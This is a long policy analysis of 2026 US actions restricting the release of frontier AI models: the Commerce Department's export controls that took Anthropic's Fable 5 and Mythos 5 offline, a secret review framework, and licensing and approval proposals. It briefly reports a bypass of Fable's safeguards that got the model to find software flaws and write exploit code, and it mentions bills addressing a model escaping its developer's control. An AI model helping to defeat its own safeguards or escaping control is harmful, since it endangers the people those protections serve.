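In June 2026, about three months before the White House accord, the Trump administration imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, which led the company to switch them off worldwide. It also asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of one of its own. In August the administration finished a framework for reviewing new models but did not publish it. This account draws on public documents and on the work of reporters who saw letters or spoke to unnamed people.

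| Date in 2026 | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | The White House refuses to let Anthropic widen access to Mythos Preview | Press reports |
| 2 June | Trump signs an order for voluntary reviews | Published text |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switches both off | Company statement, and a letter that reporters saw |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for approved organisations, and GPT-5.6 starts with a small group | A letter that reporters saw, and a company statement |
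| 30 June | The department lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day | Company statement, and a letter that reporters saw |
| 8 July | The government clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | Press report |
| 3–4 August | The White House announces that the framework is finished and shows it to invited companies | An official's statement, and unnamed sources |

### A voluntary review

The administration first intervened over Mythos Preview. In the spring, the White House reportedly refused to let Anthropic give the model to more than the 50 or so organisations that already had it. Anthropic widened access in early June, so the refusal seems to have only delayed the expansion.

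Officials also considered a general system for screening new models before release. In May, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared it to the approval of new drugs (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Trump that month to praise the reported plan. Trump was due to sign a broad order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He had reportedly heard from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

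He signed a narrower one on 2 June. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), a review works as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, consults other officials and decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests behind this threshold are classified.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered.
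3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Each step is voluntary. Trump included a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Under another clause, common in executive orders, the order creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court, so a developer that entered the review and thought officials had treated it unfairly could not sue under the order.

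The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although people often describe them as a wait before public release. It sets no limit on how long only those partners may have the model. A developer that gave officials a model on 1 March could release it to partners on 31 March and, on paper, would choose the public release date itself.

### How an export rule became a worldwide ban

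Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed their findings to the Treasury secretary. Rasser describes what followed as a 24-hour scramble. Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

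The department has not published its letter, but Bloomberg saw a copy. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic provided either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

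Lutnick did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans. They lost access because of how the rule worked:

1. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. The letter therefore covered a French engineer in Ohio as well as one in Paris.
2. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have helped to fix the problem.
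3. The requirement took effect immediately.
4. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.
5. The company could be sure of obeying only if it switched off both models for everyone.

Even a good nationality check would have left Anthropic exposed. If 100 million foreigners had tried to log in and the check had wrongly passed one in 1,000, it would have let in 100,000 of them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need such checks. If developers introduce them, Americans may have to show a passport to use a chatbot, because a company cannot identify foreigners without checking everyone.

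It is also unclear whether the law allows this. According to a *Harvard Law Review* analysis cited by Rasser, the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends a question to a model on American servers. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that the government had no legal authority for the order.

### Was the danger real?

Lutnick cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology which an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but he did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

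There is a good case for acting on such a warning. Anthropic itself claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable is the same model behind filters. When another large technology company demonstrates a way past the filters, officials cannot tell within hours how much it unlocks. The developer may assure them that it is harmless, but would lose money from a shutdown. Access to a hosted model can be restored later, while leaving it available could allow irreversible harm, such as an attack on a hospital.

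According to Anthropic, however, this bypass only got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same task to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested could produce the same exploit code. The models tested included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If these results are right, Fable posed almost no marginal risk, and the government removed it for something people could do with several other models.

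Anthropic ran these tests itself and stood to benefit from the result. It also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That supports Anthropic's general view of the filters, but it does not settle how serious the bypass looked on 12 June. The administration has not published any evidence, so outsiders can compare Anthropic's detailed account only with a one-sentence accusation.

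Shutting the models off while officials checked could have been right even if the reported bypass turned out to be harmless. Suppose there was a 2% chance that the bypass would let attackers do $5 billion of damage if Fable stayed online, an expected loss of $100 million, and that three days of testing would settle the question. If the shutdown cost users $20 million a day, three days would cost $60 million and eighteen days would cost $360 million. On these invented figures, the government would have been right to suspend access on Friday but should have restored it by the middle of the following week. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review for such cases.

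He also argues that the right response to a narrow bypass could be a patch and monitoring while the model stays available. Anthropic eventually patched this bypass with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless coding requests more often. The government may have been right to insist on the filter, but nobody has explained why Americans had to lose access while Anthropic built it.

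### Restoring access one list at a time

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and to the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios, which saw the letter. The controls on Fable stayed in place until 30 June, 18 days after they began. Lutnick's letter lifting them, which Reuters saw, listed what Anthropic had agreed to do. According to DW, the company would look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

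The order covered two models, but it ended with Anthropic making promises about models that did not exist yet. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and may have been glad to make these promises, but it is hard to call them voluntary when the government was blocking its newest products. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a public post by Lutnick saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the president had signed an order four weeks earlier disclaiming any requirement for approval.

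OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. It had planned to open the model to everyone but started with a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Sam Altman calling this "bad news" and promising to work with the government towards general access as fast as possible. The government allowed a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI objected to such reviews becoming normal and said they were not sustainable.

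### Why critics call it licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. The government influences which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Developers may refuse its requests, but since 12 June they have all known that the Commerce Department can take a model off the market within hours. Conner argues that this threat makes a White House request work much like an order.

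Conner has no evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI. He infers that the company drew a lesson from what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The inference is plausible, because OpenAI gave up a launch it wanted and said publicly that it was unhappy about it. But a company might also grant such a request because it is concerned about security or wants to stay on good terms with a large customer. Whatever its motive, OpenAI waited for permission before a broad launch, which is the main thing a licence requires.

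In some respects an openly mandatory licence would be better for developers. Licensing laws usually specify what applicants must prove and how they can challenge a refusal. Under the voluntary system, a company can feel obliged to take part without these protections. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the result could be worse than the previous administration's rules. Semafor quotes him calling it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome".

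Conner also worries that the administration could abuse this power. It could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical. But the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it sought limits on how the military used its models, and a senior Pentagon official had called its chief executive "a liar".

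None of this proves that the June order was retaliation. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Rasser's case for reform does not depend on the motive. But if Lutnick had published his evidence, people could have judged whether a company on good terms with the Pentagon would have received the same letter.

### The framework that companies had to memorise

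The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official announced that it was complete but would not describe its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order had not classified the framework, but the official said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials showed the final version to invited companies but did not let them photograph or scan it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the companies were essentially relying on memory.

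Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended these meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in August, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either. During a review, models would stay in high-security environments, and the government would keep detailed logs of who used them. Various officials would take part, with no single office in charge. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Late testing lets reviewers examine roughly the same model that customers will get, but by then the developer has spent most of the model's budget and may have promised a launch date.

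The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that a model causes before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July. The government could therefore know about a break-in while other companies at risk of a similar one do not.

There are sound reasons to keep some details secret. A developer that knew the exact test could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign spy agency could learn which kinds of attack American officials feared most. But these reasons do not apply to the length of a review or how to appeal. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups from the left and right made roughly this distinction in a letter on 9 September. They accepted that some portions might have to stay confidential but asked for the standards, requirements and structure. Chris McGuire, who studies technology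 and national security at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling" in an interview with Fortune (2026).

In September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework and the legal reasoning behind it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The administration had not published the framework by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Developers also cannot learn from the September accord what the government's review requires. The accord covers the companies' own controls, which will include monitoring whether their models access other systems in unexpected ways, CNA reported in December.

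### Five questions about the review

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that a government can, in principle, reasonably review frontier models before release. Governments have reviewed other technologies with military uses for decades. She objects to a review that depends on officials' discretion and their relationships with companies, and proposes five questions that developers, their customers and members of Congress should be able to answer.

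| Question | What outsiders knew | What De Mooy proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | The NSA director applies a classified threshold | Public categories of dangerous ability, and a public measure that tells developers when to expect a review |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days, with nothing on what happens afterwards | A maximum period, then release unless the government invokes a named legal power |
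| Who gets early access? | About 100 organisations had it in early August, chosen by unpublished criteria | Criteria that outsiders can examine |
| How can a developer object? | The order creates no enforceable right | A written explanation and an appeal to another authority |
| What does the public learn? | Very little, and officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments | Yearly statistics, and prompt notice of any restriction |

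A government can publish a threshold for review without revealing how it assesses products. For decades, export rules for encryption stated the key length at which a product needed review, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training, which a developer knows in advance. Some laws and bills have used a threshold of 10^26 operations. De Mooy would use such a number only to select models for closer examination, because a little further training can make a model more dangerous while hardly changing the total.

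De Mooy's second proposal, release by default when the 30 days run out, would matter most to a developer. Without it, the reviewers lose nothing by delaying, while the company can lose its lead. Release by default would put the pressure on the reviewers instead, but an understaffed office might let a dangerous model through because it missed a deadline. De Mooy answers that the government could still restrict the model, as long as it named the law it was using and gave its reasons. That divides the burden fairly if a suitable law exists. If none does, officials would have to either allow the release or stretch a law meant for something else, as critics think they did in June.

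### Large companies and open models

Keeping the rules secret gives an advantage to the companies that have read them. Gold reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its talks. A start-up that trains a powerful model may not know whether it needs a review, how to store the model for the review, or whom to call. Semafor found that companies were worried that firms that had not been briefed would stay out of the review because they knew too little about it.

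The burden in June fell mostly on the largest developers. Anthropic lost sales of its two newest models for nearly three weeks, while small companies carried on as before. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework and avoid the work of a review. Incumbents are therefore more likely to benefit later, when a newcomer reaches the frontier and has to meet standards that its established rivals helped to edit. Publishing the framework would remove much of this advantage with little harm to security.

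The reported exemption for open models is harder to defend as a safety measure, because open models are the ones that the government could not correct after release. If Anthropic's tests are right, Kimi K2.7 could do everything that got Fable suspended, yet it stayed available throughout the suspension.

The exemption has some logic. The US government cannot require a Chinese company to submit its model, so a review of open models would mainly burden American developers, including universities and small firms. Axios also reports a provision that rules out using the framework to restrict open models after their release, when restrictions would achieve little. But neither point explains why an American company should skip a review before it publishes the weights of a very capable model, which is the last time a review could help. Officials seem to have recognized this problem. Mitchell (2026)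 reports in *SCOOP* that in August they told companies they were considering whether to include open models.

### Defenders and customers abroad

In his order of 2 June, Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools to defend their systems. Ten days later, the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to withdraw its strongest defensive tool from everyone who had it. The withdrawal did not affect attackers who relied on other models. Axios reports that it also weakened the cyber defences of American allies.

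The restoration of access favoured Americans. Lutnick's first list restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. When Fable came back, Anthropic was still negotiating access for other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, in the US and abroad. A European power company in that programme could have lost the model because of a warning it had never seen, and the order did not require American officials to consider the company's losses.

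De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks now know a government decision can switch off an important supplier without warning. Rasser thinks such shutdowns will push foreign customers towards Chinese models, which are already cheaper and nearly as capable. He offers no figures for how many customers left in June, and an 18-day interruption may have been too short to change many contracts. But a foreign bank choosing a supplier for the next five years has to consider the risk of another shutdown. If the bank chose a downloadable Chinese model, neither Anthropic nor the US government could monitor how people used it, so the controls would have made misuse harder to detect.

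### Control by officials and control by the public

A government's decision counts as collective control, but in June one cabinet secretary, Lutnick, decided who could use two models, and the public could not see his reasons or his list of permitted users. Members of Congress knew little more. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans sent him twelve questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which law he had used, who could restore access, whether he had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and whether the department had tested other models against the same standard. They had inferred a probable legal basis from press accounts and conversations with experts.

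Defenders of the administration can answer that voters elected the president and can remove his party, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's managers or the staff of an independent agency. They can add that Congress could not have voted within a day of Amazon's warning. These are good reasons to let an executive act first in an emergency. But elections are a weak check on a framework that voters cannot read, and the need for speed on 12 June does not explain why the administration was still withholding its evidence months later.

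A law would let Congress decide in advance what officials may restrict and what they must prove, and courts would check whether officials had followed it. People who otherwise disagree support this approach. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional vote to overturn the decision. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, told Fortune (2026) that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

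Rasser argues that the existing arrangement is already open to industry capture and political misuse, the usual objections to a new agency. In June the government removed one company's product based on a claim by another AI developer, without any known independent test. An agency with fixed terms for its leaders, protected funding and a duty to publish its findings would be harder to influence than a single secretary who answers to the president. Its officials could still make mistakes, and they might be slower or more cautious than the public would want. But if they had suspended Fable on 12 June, they would have had to put their evidence in writing, and a judge could have asked them why Kimi K2.7 was still online.

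## What legal powers over release exist, and what would an approval system need?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market using export rules that Congress had written for other purposes. Rasser thinks the United States lacked both an agency able to evaluate the model and a law stating what officials could do with the result. Without such a law, officials resort to unsuitable emergency tools even if an agency can evaluate the model. If they have legal power but no evaluator, they can act on claims nobody has checked.

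### Four strengths of legal power

| Power | Can officials stop a release? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No | California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act |
| Required audit | No, but an outsider checks the developer's work | The audit rules in the proposed FRONTIER Act |
| Restriction or withdrawal | Yes, usually once the model is out | The European Union's AI Act |
| Approval before release | Yes, by withholding permission | China's filing rules, as critics describe them |

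California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by its release. They must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but no official can use the law to block a release, so the developer decides whether to release a risky model that its own framework permits.

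In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaces the ban with disclosure requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. An early version of another California bill, Senate Bill 813, would have let private bodies chosen by the state certify developers that volunteered, and certification would have helped those developers defend themselves in court.

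The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 training operations, then test the model and reduce any serious risks. The developer does not need permission to release the model, but the Commission can evaluate it and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

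Chinese rules from 2023 require AI services that could shape public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file with the government. The rules apply only to services offered to the public, so a company can train a model and use it internally without filing. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) argues that officials turned this registration into a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and politics. Loesel wrote it to oppose American vetting and is not a neutral source on Chinese law, but any filing requirement works as a licence if a company cannot launch until an official accepts the filing.

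For hosted models, a power to withdraw may be nearly as good as a power to approve, provided that officials act before much harm occurs. For open-weight models, it is close to useless, because neither a withdrawal order nor a fine can bring back copies that people have already downloaded. An authority's decision about these models can make a difference only if approval is required before release.

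### How approval works

Under approval regulation, a developer must convince a regulator that its product is safe enough before selling it. The regulator does not have to prove that the product is dangerous. The best-known regulator of this kind is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose powers grew out of two disasters.

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. It killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) recounts how Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could then sell the drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days.

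This deadline nearly let thalidomide onto the American market. Frances Kelsey, the FDA official who reviewed the drug from 1960, kept asking the company for more evidence, and each request restarted the clock. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days, required evidence that a drug was effective as well as safe, and ended automatic approval.

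Salvador proposes a similar system for AI models trained with computing power above some high threshold. It is based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft.

| Stage | New drug | Frontier model in Salvador's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main work | The company submits laboratory and animal results, and the FDA has 30 days to stop the first human trial | The developer describes the model, its expected abilities and its security, and may not train it without authorisation |
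| During the work | The company tests the drug on larger and larger groups | The regulator monitors training and lists what the model must satisfy, and the developer plans an experiment for each item |
| Before sale | The FDA approves the drug or tells the company what is wrong | The developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results |
| After sale | The company reports side effects, and the FDA can withdraw approval | The developer follows the conditions on a "deployment card" |

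A developer that fails at any stage cannot legally continue to the next. For example, the regulator might require that a model give novices no meaningful help with making a known pathogen. If novices did much better with the model than with only the internet, the developer would have to change the model and repeat the experiment. The deployment card can also limit how the developer releases a model, for instance by permitting hosted access but not publication of the weights.

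Approval at several stages would have covered the break-ins of 2026, which happened before release. But Salvador admits that a developer could use a model internally without telling the regulator. Deciding what to require for approval is an even harder problem. Aircraft engineers know many of the ways a wing can fail and can test one by bending it until it breaks, but nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI model can fail, or reliable tests for all the known ones.

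The comparison with drugs has its own weaknesses. A drug trial does not have to account for criminals who stay out of the trial and misuse the product later. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas an AI regulator would have to decide which changes to a model need a new application. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, treats publishing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

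### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by approving a harmful model or by keeping a good one from people who need it. Suppose a model would bring $200 million in benefits but might cause a $5 billion loss. The regulator should approve it if the chance of that loss is below 4%, because the expected loss is then smaller than the benefit.

Now suppose the official would get the full blame for a disaster but hear about only a tenth of the lost benefits, because most people never learn what a blocked model could have done for them. The official weighs the same possible loss against only $20 million in benefits and approves the model only if the chance of disaster is below 0.4%. The official therefore blocks every model with a risk between 0.4% and 4%, even though releasing it would do more good than harm on average.

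The same bias makes reviews too long. Suppose each month of testing delays $20 million of benefits. If the first month reduces the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%, it saves $50 million in expected losses, which justifies the delay. If the second month reduces the chance only from 1% to 0.8%, it saves $10 million, less than the delay costs. But the official, who notices only $2 million of that cost, will continue testing.

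The history of drug approval gives some evidence of this effect. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half since the 1962 law. The productivity of drug research also fell in Britain over those years, but by less, so the law was probably only part of the cause.

Excessive caution is still better than approving everything. The right threshold is very low if the possible loss is an epidemic, and would be 0.04% in the example if the loss were $500 billion. The official's mistake is ignoring most of the benefits, which the law can require officials to count. In the July text of the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. An official could still choose pessimistic numbers, but would have to defend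 them.

### What a fair system needs

Developers need to know in advance whether a rule applies to them. The July FRONTIER Act would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have faced full independent assessments. Private verification organisations licensed by the government would have carried these out. These thresholds are clear, but they measure size rather than danger. The July text let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if a more efficient training method made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to change the law.

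The text handled marginal risk better. It did not count information that people could already find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, so a developer could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one.

If an approval system sets a deadline for review, it needs a rule for what happens when the deadline passes without a decision. Under the 1938 drug law, the company could then sell the drug, but under the 1962 law it had to keep waiting. Rasser would put the burden on the government. Review before release would take 30 days, an order restricting a model would need independently validated written findings, and the order would lapse if officials missed their deadlines. That is sensible for a hosted model, because officials could still act later. But if a model might help amateurs cause an epidemic, it would be reckless to apply the same rule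 to its weights, and the developer should have to wait.

A regulator with deadlines also needs enough staff to meet them. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has aimed to decide by set dates. Reviews became much faster, but the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. An AI regulator would have trouble hiring reviewers too, since the companies it regulates can pay them far more.

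Fees and staff shortages can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Salvador credits aircraft certification for the safety record of American airlines, which had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the 346 people who died abroad in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft after leaving much of the work to Boeing employees.

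Under the FRONTIER Act, private assessors would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be unsafe. This threat discourages leniency, but it also gives assessors the same reason as the official in the example to be too cautious. An assessor can protect its licence by identifying the fault and recommending an adequate correction, so honest reporting would at least be safer for it than leniency or excessive caution.

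Political misuse is harder to prevent. Loesel argues that any administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions. It might first ask for proof that a model will not help build cyberweapons, and later ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. The law can make this harder by listing the only dangers that justify a refusal, requiring written reasons, and letting a developer appeal to a judge. It also matters who can dismiss the regulator. The July FRONTIER Act would have let the commerce secretary appoint the official who wrote the rules, which offers much less protection than the fixed terms Rasser recommends.

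### Is approval a prior restraint on speech?

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before anyone has heard it, rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts almost never allow one. If releasing an AI model counts as speech under the First Amendment, requiring permission to release one could be unconstitutional.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) say the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The main precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s without the export licence the government required. A district court agreed with him that software could be speech, as did a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states in 1999. The panel left open whether object code, the form of a program that only machines normally read, is protected, though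 Mark and Scher read it as denying protection. The court later withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case. Model weights resemble object code in that people cannot read them as an argument or explanation, but no binding ruling settles whether weights are protected.

Even if a court treated weights as speech, an approval system could still be constitutional with the right procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state board that approves films before cinemas can show them must decide quickly and, if it wants to stop a film, must go to court and prove its case. A system like Salvador's would fail this test because it makes the developer prove that its model is safe, but a system that required officials to persuade a judge would probably pass.

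Courts are more lenient when a permit has nothing to do with what somebody wants to say. In 2002 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's permit system for large events in parks. The system had clear standards and allowed appeals to a court. A regulator that tests whether a model can break into a hospital's computers has a good argument that it is judging what the model does. But it would be judging speech if it asked whether the model's answers are patriotic, so Loesel's worst case would also be the easiest to challenge.

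Mark and Scher expect more trouble from administrative law than from the First Amendment. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, which gave opponents of the June order a recent precedent. Legion LegalTech relies on the doctrine in its lawsuit. Even with permission from Congress, an agency that needed a year to write each rule would fall behind the models. Congress could reduce this problem by writing the basic standard into the law and letting the agency update the tests.

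### Proposals in December 2026

No American law requires approval before the release of an AI model, but several members of Congress want such a law or something close to it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Power over release | Status in early December 2026 |
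|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | A developer needs approval before release | Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan's revision) | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Trahan's Republican co-author has not joined the revision |
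| AI Kill Switch Act (Representatives Lieu and Moran) | The Homeland Security Department can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In committee since July |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department can ask a federal judge to halt a model | Private draft shared with members of Congress |
| National AI Charter Act (Representative Jayapal) | Companies need a charter, and high-risk systems need approval | Outline, not yet a bill |

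The SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release, and it would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve. Rep. Sara Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That authority would begin almost at once, but most other rules would take effect after 18 months. By comparison, Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months.

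The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan project. Under the July version, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). That version would also have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws. It would also add audits of companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

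The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the incident that prompted it, because of how it defines the systems and incidents it covers. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

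Anthropic has called since June for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, and Amodei repeated the call on 30 November. The power in the company's draft bill is narrow, judging by Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department would have to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other agency could suspend a model. Under this rule, officials would probably have lost a case against Fable in June if Anthropic's tests of the bypass were right. Anthropic benefits from making such orders difficult, but requiring evidence before a judge is also the best protection against an order based on a rival's complaint, as long as the judge can grant a short suspension while experts investigate.

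Some politicians consider approval too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Under such a ban, no evidence of safety would earn one of these systems a licence. Jayapal would regulate companies as well as models, requiring Congress to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies would then have a strong reason to lobby the politicians who decided whether they could operate, which would increase the risk of capture.

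Loesel would not require a licence. He would rely on companies voluntarily giving new models to CAISI a few weeks before release, which needs no new law and gives officials time to prepare for threats. But he made this argument in May, and in June the government blocked two models without a licensing law, so refusing to pass one does not keep the government out of release decisions. A new law might not either, unless Congress also barred officials from improvising other ways to block releases, as Anthropic's draft would.

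None of the federal proposals had become law by early December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). If he vetoed the bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

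## Can the public take part in release decisions?

Even if Congress passed a law on AI releases, voters would influence the release of any particular model only through the officials they elect. Since 2023, several AI companies have directly asked members of the public for their views, but mostly on how a chatbot should behave rather than whether to release it.

### Four meanings of democratising AI

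Companies that speak of "democratising AI" may mean more than wider use or shared governance. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four aims:

- Use: more people can use AI, for example because it is cheap or easy to operate.
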